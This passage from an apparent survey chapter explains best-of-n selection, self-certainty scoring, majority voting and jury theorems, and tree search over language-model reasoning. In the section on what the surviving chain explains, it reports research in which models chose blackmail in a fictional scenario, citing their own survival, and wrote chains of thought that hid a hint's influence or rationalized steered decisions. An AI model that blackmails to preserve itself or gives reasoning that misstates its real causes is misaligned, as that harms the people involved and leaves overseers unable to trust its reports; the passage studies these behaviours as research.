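The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is not inevitable. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result at large $n$ depends almost entirely on how accurate the scorer is among the candidates it ranks highest. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1 percent of the model's possible outputs nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still select poorly in best-of-n. If its errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, more candidates always help. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality, and selection does no better than a random draw.

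Gui and colleagues found few failures of this kind in public collections of 32 candidates per question, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, instructions and programming. All of the failures were in code generation. This is reassuring for small searches, but as Gui and colleagues point out, results from 32 candidates can't rule out a decline at 1,000.

Several other results point to limits of a different kind:

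- Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts at coding problems is often below 10 once a wrong answer that passes has a cost.
- *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with grading by people. Some solutions passed the automatic check but not the human one, and the gap did not close as the number of samples grew.
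- *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models as judges of research agents. They were less accurate at picking the one good candidate from among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single rival.

Arithmetic explains some of the drop in the last result. A judge that is right in 90 percent of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the good candidate above all five rivals only 59 percent of the time.

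How well best-of-n works also depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that if the goal is to beat a rival answer as often as possible, best-of-n is as good as any method that samples and scores answers, up to a constant factor. More cautious methods can do better if the goal is the highest average quality, because the size of a win affects average quality but not how often an answer wins.

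### Scoring by the model's own certainty

A separate reward model may seem to rule out any claim that the generator judges its own work. Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use a score that comes from the generator itself. Self-certainty measures how far the network's probabilities for the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary are from being equal, averaged over the $m$ tokens of the response:

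$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{mV}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

In the earlier three-token vocabulary of "market", "beach" and "moon", equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent give about 0.31, and 82, 15 and 3 percent give about 0.77. The network already computes these probabilities to write the text, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

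The score does help identify correct answers. Kang and colleagues drew 64 candidates per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH, the candidate with the highest self-certainty was right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 48.0 percent for a single run that always took the most probable token. Counting answers, which the next section covers, reached 63.4 percent. An ideal selector would have scored far higher than either method. On GSM8K, self-certainty reached 88.9 percent, while a reward model trained to grade individual steps reached 95.2 percent.

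One of the paper's examples shows that the score can favor a wrong answer. A shopper buys 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, but every second glass costs only 60 percent of that price, so the correct total is 64 dollars. The candidate with the highest self-certainty, 17.13, applied the discount again and again and arrived at 12.50. A correct candidate scored 16.94. Self-certainty measures how certain the network is about each next token, which is different from certainty that the conclusion is true, although the two often go together.

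A related measure is surprisal, which is high when the network gave its own output a low probability. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) used it to choose among programs that a computer could also run and test, and reports results matching those of an ideal selector. This setting is much easier than mathematics without a checker. The model already succeeded in 53 percent of single attempts at the programming tasks, and 16 attempts nearly always included a success.

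With self-certainty, the score at least comes from the network that wrote the candidates. But the outer program calculates the average and compares the candidates, and no run of the network has access to the other runs' scores. A person's racing pulse also comes from the person, and an observer could use it to predict which answers they will get right, but that would not show that the person had weighed the answers. A later section discusses whether a scorer's standard belongs to the agent.

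### What the surviving chain explains

A user of a best-of-n system sees one chain of thought, which the model finished writing before the program selected it. The chain can therefore contain reasons for its answer, but not the reason the program returned that answer rather than another. In the glasses example, the model justifies its answer of 12.50 dollars with a series of shrinking prices. The program returned that answer because 17.13 is greater than 16.94, and neither number appears in the chain.

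Selection also makes the surviving chain unrepresentative of the chains the model generates. Suppose a model expresses doubt about its method in half of its chains, and the scorer ranks those chains lower. With 16 candidates, the user will see a doubtful chain only if all 16 are doubtful, which happens about once in 65,000 questions. A reader who sees only the selected chains would conclude that the model almost never expresses doubt, when it does so in half of its chains.

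Even without selection, one chain is a poor guide to how a model reaches its decisions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this by cutting a chain at some sentence and having the model write the rest again many times, a method called resampling. From each of four models, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail an employee. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations and compared outcomes when the sentence's content was present with outcomes when it never reappeared.

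Some chains included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which read like a motive. Yet removing them had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. They were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove, disappearing for good after one to four rounds of resampling. Sentences that set out a plan had much more influence. This shows that the written statements affected the decision less than a reader would naturally assume, though a tendency toward self-preservation could still have affected it without appearing in the text.

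Macar and colleagues also studied influences that chains don't mention. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and selected 40 questions where the hint changed its answers. For each, they took a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the beginning of that chain. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. No single step was obviously wrong. The hint had slightly influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often.

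In some cases the decision may come before the written reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine, or answer without one. A simple statistical classifier could predict this choice well from the network's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to favor the opposite choice, the decision flipped in up to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the altered model wrote reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

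That seems to count against the basing condition, which requires that the considerations produce the conclusion. But the early prediction matched the state at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80 percent of the time, so in some cases the decision apparently changed along the way. Choosing whether to call a tool is also simpler than solving an algebra problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when it had to answer without writing any steps, so in mathematics, at least, much of the model's accuracy depends on the written steps.

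With best-of-n, a chain may therefore fail to fully explain the output in two ways. Its steps may not be what led the model to its answer, and they may not be what led the program to keep that answer. Brown and colleagues had people read 105 chains that reached the right answer to GSM8K problems, and more than 90 percent contained valid reasoning. This is evidence that the chains are good arguments, but a good argument can still fail to explain why the model reached the answer or why the program kept it.

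### A length rule, a proof checker and a reward model

The selector in best-of-n always compares numbers, so whether the selection involves weighing or basing depends on what determined those numbers. The test from the previous section is to change the considerations and see whether the choice changes.

Suppose the scorer gives the highest score to the shortest chain. A developer could replace the winning argument with nonsense of the same length, and the program would still return it. Adding ten irrelevant words to a sound argument could prevent it from being selected. This selection fails both conditions, even though each chain may contain careful weighing of its own. The rule might still improve accuracy if incorrect chains tend to be longer. Scores that aren't defined by length can also favour a particular length. Kang and colleagues found that most of the certainty measures they tried,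 though not self-certainty, favoured longer responses.

Selection by a proof checker comes much closer to satisfying the basing condition. The checker accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from what came before, so breaking one step leads to rejection, while merely renaming the variables changes nothing. The program keeps the proof because of the features that make it a good reason to believe the theorem, so the surviving chain comes close to explaining its own selection. The checker also resembles the built-in rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count as inference, since it responds to logical structure.

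This selection involves no weighing, however, because a valid proof settles the question and leaves no opposing consideration to compare it with. If one valid proof is short and illuminating and another is long and opaque, the checker accepts both, and the program just picks one, as the shopper does with the cereal boxes.

A reward model is the most promising of the three for weighing, because it reads the whole candidate and could balance a strong step against a doubtful one. The evidence on whether it does so is mixed. Gui and colleagues cite a test of step-by-step reward models in which fluent but corrupted steps could keep a high score, as one would expect if the score depended partly on how the reasoning sounds. In their own experiment, they hid the question from a reward model and had it score answers to MATH-500 problems. The answers it ranked in the top 1 percent were still right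 more often than average. Without the question, the model couldn't have been checking whether the answers were correct, so it must have picked up other signs of quality. A reward model given the question may well do more than this, but good selection alone doesn't prove it.

Even a reward model that weighed the points within each candidate perfectly would not weigh them against the points in other candidates if it scored each one in a separate run. A teacher who marks essays one at a time and gives the prize to the highest mark has based the decision on reasons, because the reasons went into the marks. But the final comparison uses only the order of the marks, so a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of 40. And if the second essay contains a fact that refutes the first, the teacher can take it into account only by remembering it when marking the first. The reward model has no such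 memory between runs, so if one chain assumes that a series converges and another proves that it doesn't, the proof will not lower the first chain's score.

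## Voting over the answers of many chains of thought

In voting, the program draws many chains for the same question, keeps only their final answers and returns the most common one. This combines the chains in one respect, because an answer's chances depend on how many other chains reached it, whereas a reward model that scores candidates one at a time judges each separately. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency, and it remains one of the most widely used ways to use extra computation on a question.

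### From chains to a count

Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question. A small program, the parser, then took the answer from the end of each chain. In one of their examples, a woman has nine eggs left to sell at two dollars each, and the chain finishes by giving the answer as 18 dollars. The parser keeps the 18 and drops the reasoning. The selector counts the answers and returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

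where $m$ is the number of chains, $a_i$ is the answer of chain $i$, and $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if chain $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it didn't.

The count estimates a probability. A model can reach the same answer through many different chains $r$, so its total probability of answering $a$ to question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$$

No program could list every possible chain, but the share of sampled chains that end in $a$ approaches this sum as the sample grows. Voting therefore estimates the most probable answer, which may not be the answer of the most probable chain. Suppose one chain has a probability of 10 percent and ends in 20, while 30 other chains have a probability of 2 percent each and all end in 18. The most probable answer is then 18, at 60 percent, even though the most probable chain ends in 20.

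Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains that the network considered more probable. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the weighting made almost no difference, because the adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for all chains. Without the adjustment, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 74.4 to 59.9 percent. This is probably partly because the sampler already draws probable chains more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice.

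PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, solved 56.5 percent of GSM8K problems when it always took the most probable token, and 74.4 percent with voting. The best earlier result was 55 percent, from a model with a trained verifier. Weaker models gained less. UL2-20B improved from 4.1 to 7.3 percent on GSM8K, and on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words it scored zero with or without voting, since a vote can't select an answer that no chain contains. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. Two essays are almost never identical, so voting on them would need another way to test whether they agree.

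### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual explanation of why voting works goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For $n$ voters it is

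$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five voters are each right 60 percent of the time, exactly three are right with probability 34.6 percent, exactly four with 25.9 percent and all five with 7.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 68 percent of the time. This rises to 85 percent with 25 such voters and 98 percent with 101. When each voter is worse than chance, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time with five voters and 2 percent with 101.

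Most questions for language models have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even a model with only 30 percent accuracy can win if its wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. For example, if each of seven wrong answers comes up 10 percent of the time, the right answer will win a vote over 100 chains more than 99 percent of the time.

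Now suppose that each chain still gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, but gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and the rest scatter. Adding chains now makes the vote more likely to be wrong. A vote over 100 chains is right about 11 percent of the time, over 400 chains less than 1 percent, and over 1,000 chains less than once in 10,000.

A vote thus converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. How fast it converges depends on the lead. If the two most common answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the leader beats its rival 95 percent of the time after roughly

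$$n \approx 2.7 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

chains, by the usual bell-curve approximation. This is about 11 chains when the two have 60 and 20 percent, but nearly 190 when they have 40 and 30 percent.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that this kind of failure is common on hard questions. Two small models without reasoning training answered the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 chains per question. Voting did worse than a single chain on 56.6 percent of the questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the second, because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. If 10 percent of chains reach the right answer and a wrong answer is more common, voting can lose only 10 points on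 that question, while if the right answer leads with 40 percent, voting can gain 60.

### Why independent runs fail together

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that repeated runs on one fixed question are independent draws from the same distribution, as long as the prompt and settings stay the same. On a yes-or-no question, the jury formula then holds exactly. If the model's chance of being right on that question is below one half, the majority becomes more reliably wrong as runs are added. Researchers often attribute such failures to correlated errors, which is misleading in this case because the runs are independent.

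The correlation appears across questions. Suppose a model faces yes-or-no questions of two kinds. On 80 percent of them, each run is right 90 percent of the time, and on the other 20 percent, each run is right only 20 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 76 percent. Putting that average into Condorcet's formula gives a majority of 25 runs a more than 99 percent chance of being right. The majority is actually right 80 percent of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong. If one run is wrong, the chance that another run on the same question is right drops from 76 to 43 percent, since the error suggests that the question is hard. The runs are correlated without influencing each other because the same network produces both from the same text.

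The closest human parallel is a jury whose members all see the same evidence. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002), jurors interpret the evidence independently, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As jurors are added, the majority becomes ever more likely to reach the ideal interpretation. But even an ideal observer can be misled, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually less than 1. Voting over a single language model's chains of thought has an even weaker guarantee, because the model may not interpret a given question well more often than not.

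The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between the theorem's two assumptions. Averaged over many questions, voters may well be better than chance, but the causes they share make their votes dependent. Holding those causes fixed makes the votes independent, but the voters will then be worse than chance on some questions.

### Panels of different models

Different models have different distributions, so a panel of them might avoid the problem. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

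For each two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors over the 1,000 pairs. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts an average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges this gives 2.18. However many judges of this kind joined the panel, the number could not exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

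The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, but judges from different companies clearly tended to depart from the human majority on the same pairs.

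The same formula applies to one model's runs across many questions. In the example with easy and hard questions, the correlation between two runs is 0.43, so 25 runs amount to 2.2 independent votes. More runs of the same model only bring the vote closer to that model's most common answers, while adding a different model can change which answer is most common.

### When voting still pays

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought, affect voting in two opposite ways. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured both effects with Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The weights are the same either way, so differences in training can't explain the results. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

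Reasoning made wrong answers more alike. On the MATH-500 competition problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38 percent of the time without reasoning and 51 percent with it. The match rate rose in all ten comparisons, which covered both model sizes and five question sets. This should hurt voting, which depends on wrong answers differing from one another. But reasoning also made the model right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent.

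The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across eight models, voting over eight chains on MATH-500 added 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. In both groups, this cut the error rate by about a quarter. Reasoning models gain less mainly because they make fewer mistakes, and eight times the computation is a lot to use for one point. Giving more weight to confident chains didn't help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none significantly beat a plain count.

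*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) similarly reports that the gains from voting level off early for modern models and sometimes turn into losses with many chains. It suggests that extra chains add noise on problems the model had already solved. Althoubi's data point to a different cause, at least for small votes, because voting almost never produced a wrong answer to a problem the model usually got right. The losses more likely come from problems where the model's most common answer is wrong, since a larger vote selects that answer more reliably.

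In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang and colleagues sorted questions by how accuracy changes as the number of votes grows. Some questions are always answered correctly or always incorrectly, however many votes are taken. Accuracy falls towards zero on some of the others, rises towards 100% on some, and follows no clear pattern on the rest. The questions on which accuracy rises need many votes and bring most of the gain, so they raise the number of votes a program uses for every question. The average question therefore needed far fewer votes than it was given.

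Voting is therefore worth the extra computation when the right answer leads by a modest margin. It wastes computation when the model is nearly always right, and makes errors more likely when a wrong answer leads. But a tally of 40 to 30 looks the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

### Agreeing on the premises and rejecting the conclusion

So far the only thing at issue has been whether the winning answer is right. A vote on final answers can also conflict with what most of the chains accept along the way. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a standard version of the problem, the discursive dilemma, which grew out of work on court decisions in the 1980s. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q). Grandi's three judges can just as well be three chains of thought:

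| | P: valid contract | Q: contract broken | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Chain 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each chain is consistent, but two of the three accept P, two accept Q, and two reject the conclusion that follows from P and Q together. Self-consistency counts only the last column, so it returns "not liable". A program that voted on each premise and then drew the conclusion would return "liable".

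What the chains vote on also affects accuracy. Suppose both premises are true and each chain judges each premise correctly 80 percent of the time, independently. A majority vote of three chains on the conclusion is right 70 percent of the time, while majority votes on the separate premises give the right conclusion 80 percent of the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the conclusion is right 93 percent of the time and voting on the premises 91 percent.

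Grandi proves that majority voting always gives a consistent set of judgments exactly when the rules linking the judgments can be written as conditions on at most two of them at a time. "If P, then R" is such a rule, but "If P and Q, then R" links three judgments and can't be rewritten as conditions on two. Almost any argument that needs two premises at once can therefore produce the dilemma.

The two winning chains in the table also contradict each other. In chain 2 there was no valid contract, though the defendant did what would have broken one, while in chain 3 there was a valid contract and the defendant kept it. Each chain's only reason for the verdict is false according to the other. A judge writing an opinion for this majority would have to choose between them, because no consistent argument contains both. The same can happen in mathematics. If one chain finds that an equation has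 the solutions 2 and 5, and another finds 1 and 6, both will answer "two" when asked how many solutions there are. Voting counts both toward the same answer, although at least one chain must be wrong about the equation.

### Why the count isn't weighing

The selector in a vote uses only the answers. As with the rule that keeps the shortest chain, a developer could replace the reasoning with nonsense, without changing the answers, and get the same result. If the parser can't interpret a chain's last line, that chain's answer isn't counted, however good its reasoning. So at the level of the outer loop, voting fails the weighing condition even when every chain meets it, just as counting ballots isn't deliberation even when the voters chose carefully.

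Voting does better on basing, the condition that the process reaches its conclusion because of the considerations. Altering a fact in the question changes the result, even though altering the reasoning in one finished chain does not. If the woman had ten eggs instead of nine, most chains would answer 20 dollars, and that answer would win the vote. The considerations affect the result through the chains, provided that the chains' conclusions depend on them. However, no part of the process compares the considerations in one chain with those in another.

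A defender of voting can reply that agreement among chains is itself a reason to accept an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues compare the method to how people become more confident when several ways of thinking about a problem lead to the same answer. The gain in accuracy from averaging one person's separate guesses is a related effect. On this view, the selector does weigh evidence, and each chain is one piece of it.

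The jury model shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each adviser is right with a known probability $p$. If one answer leads by $d$ votes, the odds that it is right are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d} \text{ to } 1$$

Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8 percent chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, this drops to 84.5 percent. Only the size of the lead matters, so an 8–6 majority is as likely to be right as a 2–0 majority. If all 14 agree, the odds are about 140,000 to 1 that they are right.

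But this calculation requires knowing $p$ for the specific question. If the model is right only 30 percent of the time on that question, the same lead is evidence against the leading answer. We can't tell from the tally which case applies, because splits of each size are equally common at 30 and 70 percent. Disagreement is also a poor sign that the majority is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61 percent of cases.

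How far to trust agreement therefore depends on its track record, which varies a great deal. Althoubi found that for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on MATH-500, agreement was higher for the right answer in about 92 percent of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with about 99.99 percent expected if they were independent. On the questions where each of Bahuguna's two models gave its most consistent answers, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for one model and 28.6 percent for the other. Dietrich and List (2004) show that when jurors share evidence, even an unlimited number of them may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

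Agreement among chains can be excellent evidence that an answer is right, but it doesn't explain why the answer is right. If 38 of 40 chains answer 18 to the egg problem, that is good evidence for 18, but 18 is right because nine eggs at two dollars each come to 18 dollars. Someone who knew only the tally could be justified in believing the answer but couldn't explain it or say what would change if the price went up.

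People can deliberate with evidence of this kind. A patient who gets the same diagnosis from four doctors out of five may ask whether the four relied on the same scan and whether the fifth is the only specialist, and then weigh the agreement against other considerations. The selector can't do this, because it applies the same rule whatever lies behind the votes. It is the developer who treats agreement as evidence, having decided before any question arrived that the most common answer would win. That decision can be reasonable, and can even result from deliberation, but it doesn't mean that anyone weighs the count on a particular question.

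### Examining the disagreements

Several experiments from 2026 examine the disagreements between chains that majority voting discards. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, first measured how many of the vote's errors could be corrected. Three open reasoning models answered 150 recent competition problems 16 times each. The vote was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7 percent of the time. The right answer was therefore present in only 43 percent of the cases where the vote was wrong, so even a perfect judge choosing among the existing chains could not have corrected most of the errors.

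Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and replaced the winning answer only if enough of the new ones agreed on a different answer. Further chains from the same model almost never changed the result, as expected if they come from the same distribution. Short programs that the model wrote and a computer ran were more useful. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A stronger model could also correct a weaker one, but using the stronger model's eight answers alone worked better than combining the two.

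He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a 2–1 split on 39.1 percent of the questions, and the minority was right in about a quarter of those splits. The researchers trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the majority, using 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new arguments. Of the classifier's changes that affected whether the answer was right, 81.2 percent were improvements. That figure may be somewhat high, since the researchers tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions. A language model that read the debates and ruled on them did more harm than good. The classifier seems to succeed by detecting signs that a minority has argued well, and most of its features don't depend on what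 the arguments say.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the method closest to weighing in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Their program, AgentAuditor, splits each chain into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, forming a tree that forks where the chains diverge. At each fork, another language model, the auditor, receives the shared steps and the next few steps on every branch. It checks the facts, logic and assumptions, then chooses a branch to follow.

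In tests with small models, AgentAuditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average, while a language model that judged whole chains did no better than the vote. The difference was greatest on questions where a minority was right and the majority was wrong, all of which a vote misses. AgentAuditor answered 65 percent of these correctly on GSM8K and 82 percent on AMC, a set of competition problems. The auditor's input also includes how many chains took each branch, and language models tend to favor the larger group. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on examples where popularity did not reliably indicate the right branch.

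At a fork, a single run of a network reads the competing steps together, so a flaw in one can count in favour of another. In the contract case, the auditor could compare the reasons for thinking the contract was valid with the reasons for thinking it wasn't, whereas a vote would only record two answers of "not liable". But AgentAuditor doesn't always settle a question this way. If several branches survive to the end with different answers, the auditor may solve the problem again by itself and choose the branch whose answer matches its own. The arguments in the surviving chains then need not affect the choice.

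## Beam search and tree search over partial reasoning

AgentAuditor compares chains at the points where they diverge, but only after all of them have finished. In a search, the program instead stops the model after a step or two, scores the unfinished chain, and then extends it, drops it, or goes back to an earlier point to try something else. In best-of-n and voting, the selector only affects which finished answer the user gets, but in a search it also affects what the model writes next.

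### Beam search over tokens and over steps

Beam search extends several unfinished texts side by side and keeps discarding all but the best few, which engineers call the beam. In its older form, familiar from machine translation, it works one token at a time. The program tries possible next tokens for each text in the beam and keeps the $b$ longer texts with the highest total log-probability,

$$\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

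Beam search is a good way to find a probable sentence, but it helps little with reasoning. The texts in the beam may differ only in wording, such as "so x is 5" and "thus x is 5", and a chain to which the network assigns a high probability may still be wrong.

Beam search over reasoning steps compares larger pieces and usually scores them by something other than their probability. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a version in which the model adds one step to each of $K$ partial chains and a scorer rates the results. The program keeps the best $b$ and has the model continue each in $K/b$ ways, which brings the total back to $K$. With $K = 64$ and $b = 8$, the program drops 56 partial chains at every step.

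The program also needs a rule for where a step ends. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) ends each step at a blank line, generates four continuations for each chain in the beam, and allows at most 20 steps. Once the chains have finished, the program can return the highest-scoring one or, in a variant that *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes, take a majority vote among the chains still in the beam.

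### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats reasoning as a tree with the question at its root. Each branch adds one step, so each node is a partial chain. The method searches the tree either breadth-first or depth-first. Breadth-first search scores all nodes at each depth and keeps the best $b$, which amounts to beam search over steps. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or the score falls too low, then returns to the previous node and tries another branch.

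The best-known test in "Tree of Thoughts" is the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers, using each once, to make 24. If the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The program then prompts the same network that proposed these steps to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

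For 10, 13 and 13, a few trial sums give 36, 16 and 10, and no combination gives 24. If the network outputs "impossible", the program prunes the branch. It keeps 6, 9 and 13. The next step, 13 − 9 = 4, leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24, so the solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

A single chain that begins with "4 + 9" can no longer solve the puzzle, although its arithmetic is correct. Yao and colleagues found that about 60 percent of single chains had failed by the end of the first step. On 100 hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4 percent with one chain and 9 percent with a vote over 100 chains. Tree search solved 45 percent when it kept one partial chain at each depth, and 74 percent when it kept five. With an ideal judge to choose among 100 independent chains, GPT-4 would have solved 49 percent, so the search that kept five found solutions that independent sampling rarely produced.

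These rates are out of date, because GPT-4 in 2023 had not been trained to work through long chains of thought. The puzzle also has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations, few enough for an ordinary program to check in an instant. The experiment showed that judging partial solutions early helped a language model on a task where an early mistake rules out a solution and is easy to spot.

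### Monte Carlo tree search

Breadth-first search never returns to a branch it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, keeps the whole tree and decides where to look next on the basis of everything it has tried so far. It repeats four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score until it reaches a node with no branches.
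2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps from there.
3. Evaluation: a scorer estimates how promising the new partial chains are, or the model continues them to the end.
4. Backup: the program adds the result to the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

The selection score has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) uses a formula called PUCT, which in its common form is

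$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the visits to step $a$ so far, $n(a)$ is the number of those visits, $N$ is the total number of visits to all the alternatives, and $p(a)$ is the probability the network gives to the step. The programmer sets the constant $c$. The older rule, UCT, ignores the network's probabilities and uses the bonus $c\sqrt{\ln N / n(a)}$ instead.

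Suppose two steps are equally probable and $c$ is 1. Step A averages 0.6 after eight visits, and step B averages 0.4 after one. A scores 0.6 + 0.17 = 0.77 and B scores 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15, so the program tries B again despite its lower average. If that visit ends in failure, with a value of 0, B's average drops to 0.2 and its score to 0.73. A now scores 0.78, so the program returns to it. When the budget runs out, programs in the style of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, favour the step with the most visits.

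### Scoring an unfinished chain

An unfinished chain of thought has no answer to check against an answer key or a test, so the scorer has to estimate whether it will lead to a correct answer.

The easiest way to evaluate partial results is to prompt the same network, which requires no further training. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues had the network rate each set of remaining numbers in a separate prompt. For tasks such as creative writing, where a passage is hard to rate alone, they put several partial results into one prompt and had the network vote for the most promising.

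A developer can also train a second network, either a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct, or an outcome value model, which predicts whether the partial chain will end in a right answer. A process reward model could rate the step 4 + 9 = 13 highly because the sum is correct, while a good outcome value model would put the chain's chance of success near zero. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists the cost of those labels and poor transfer to new subjects among the field's main problems.

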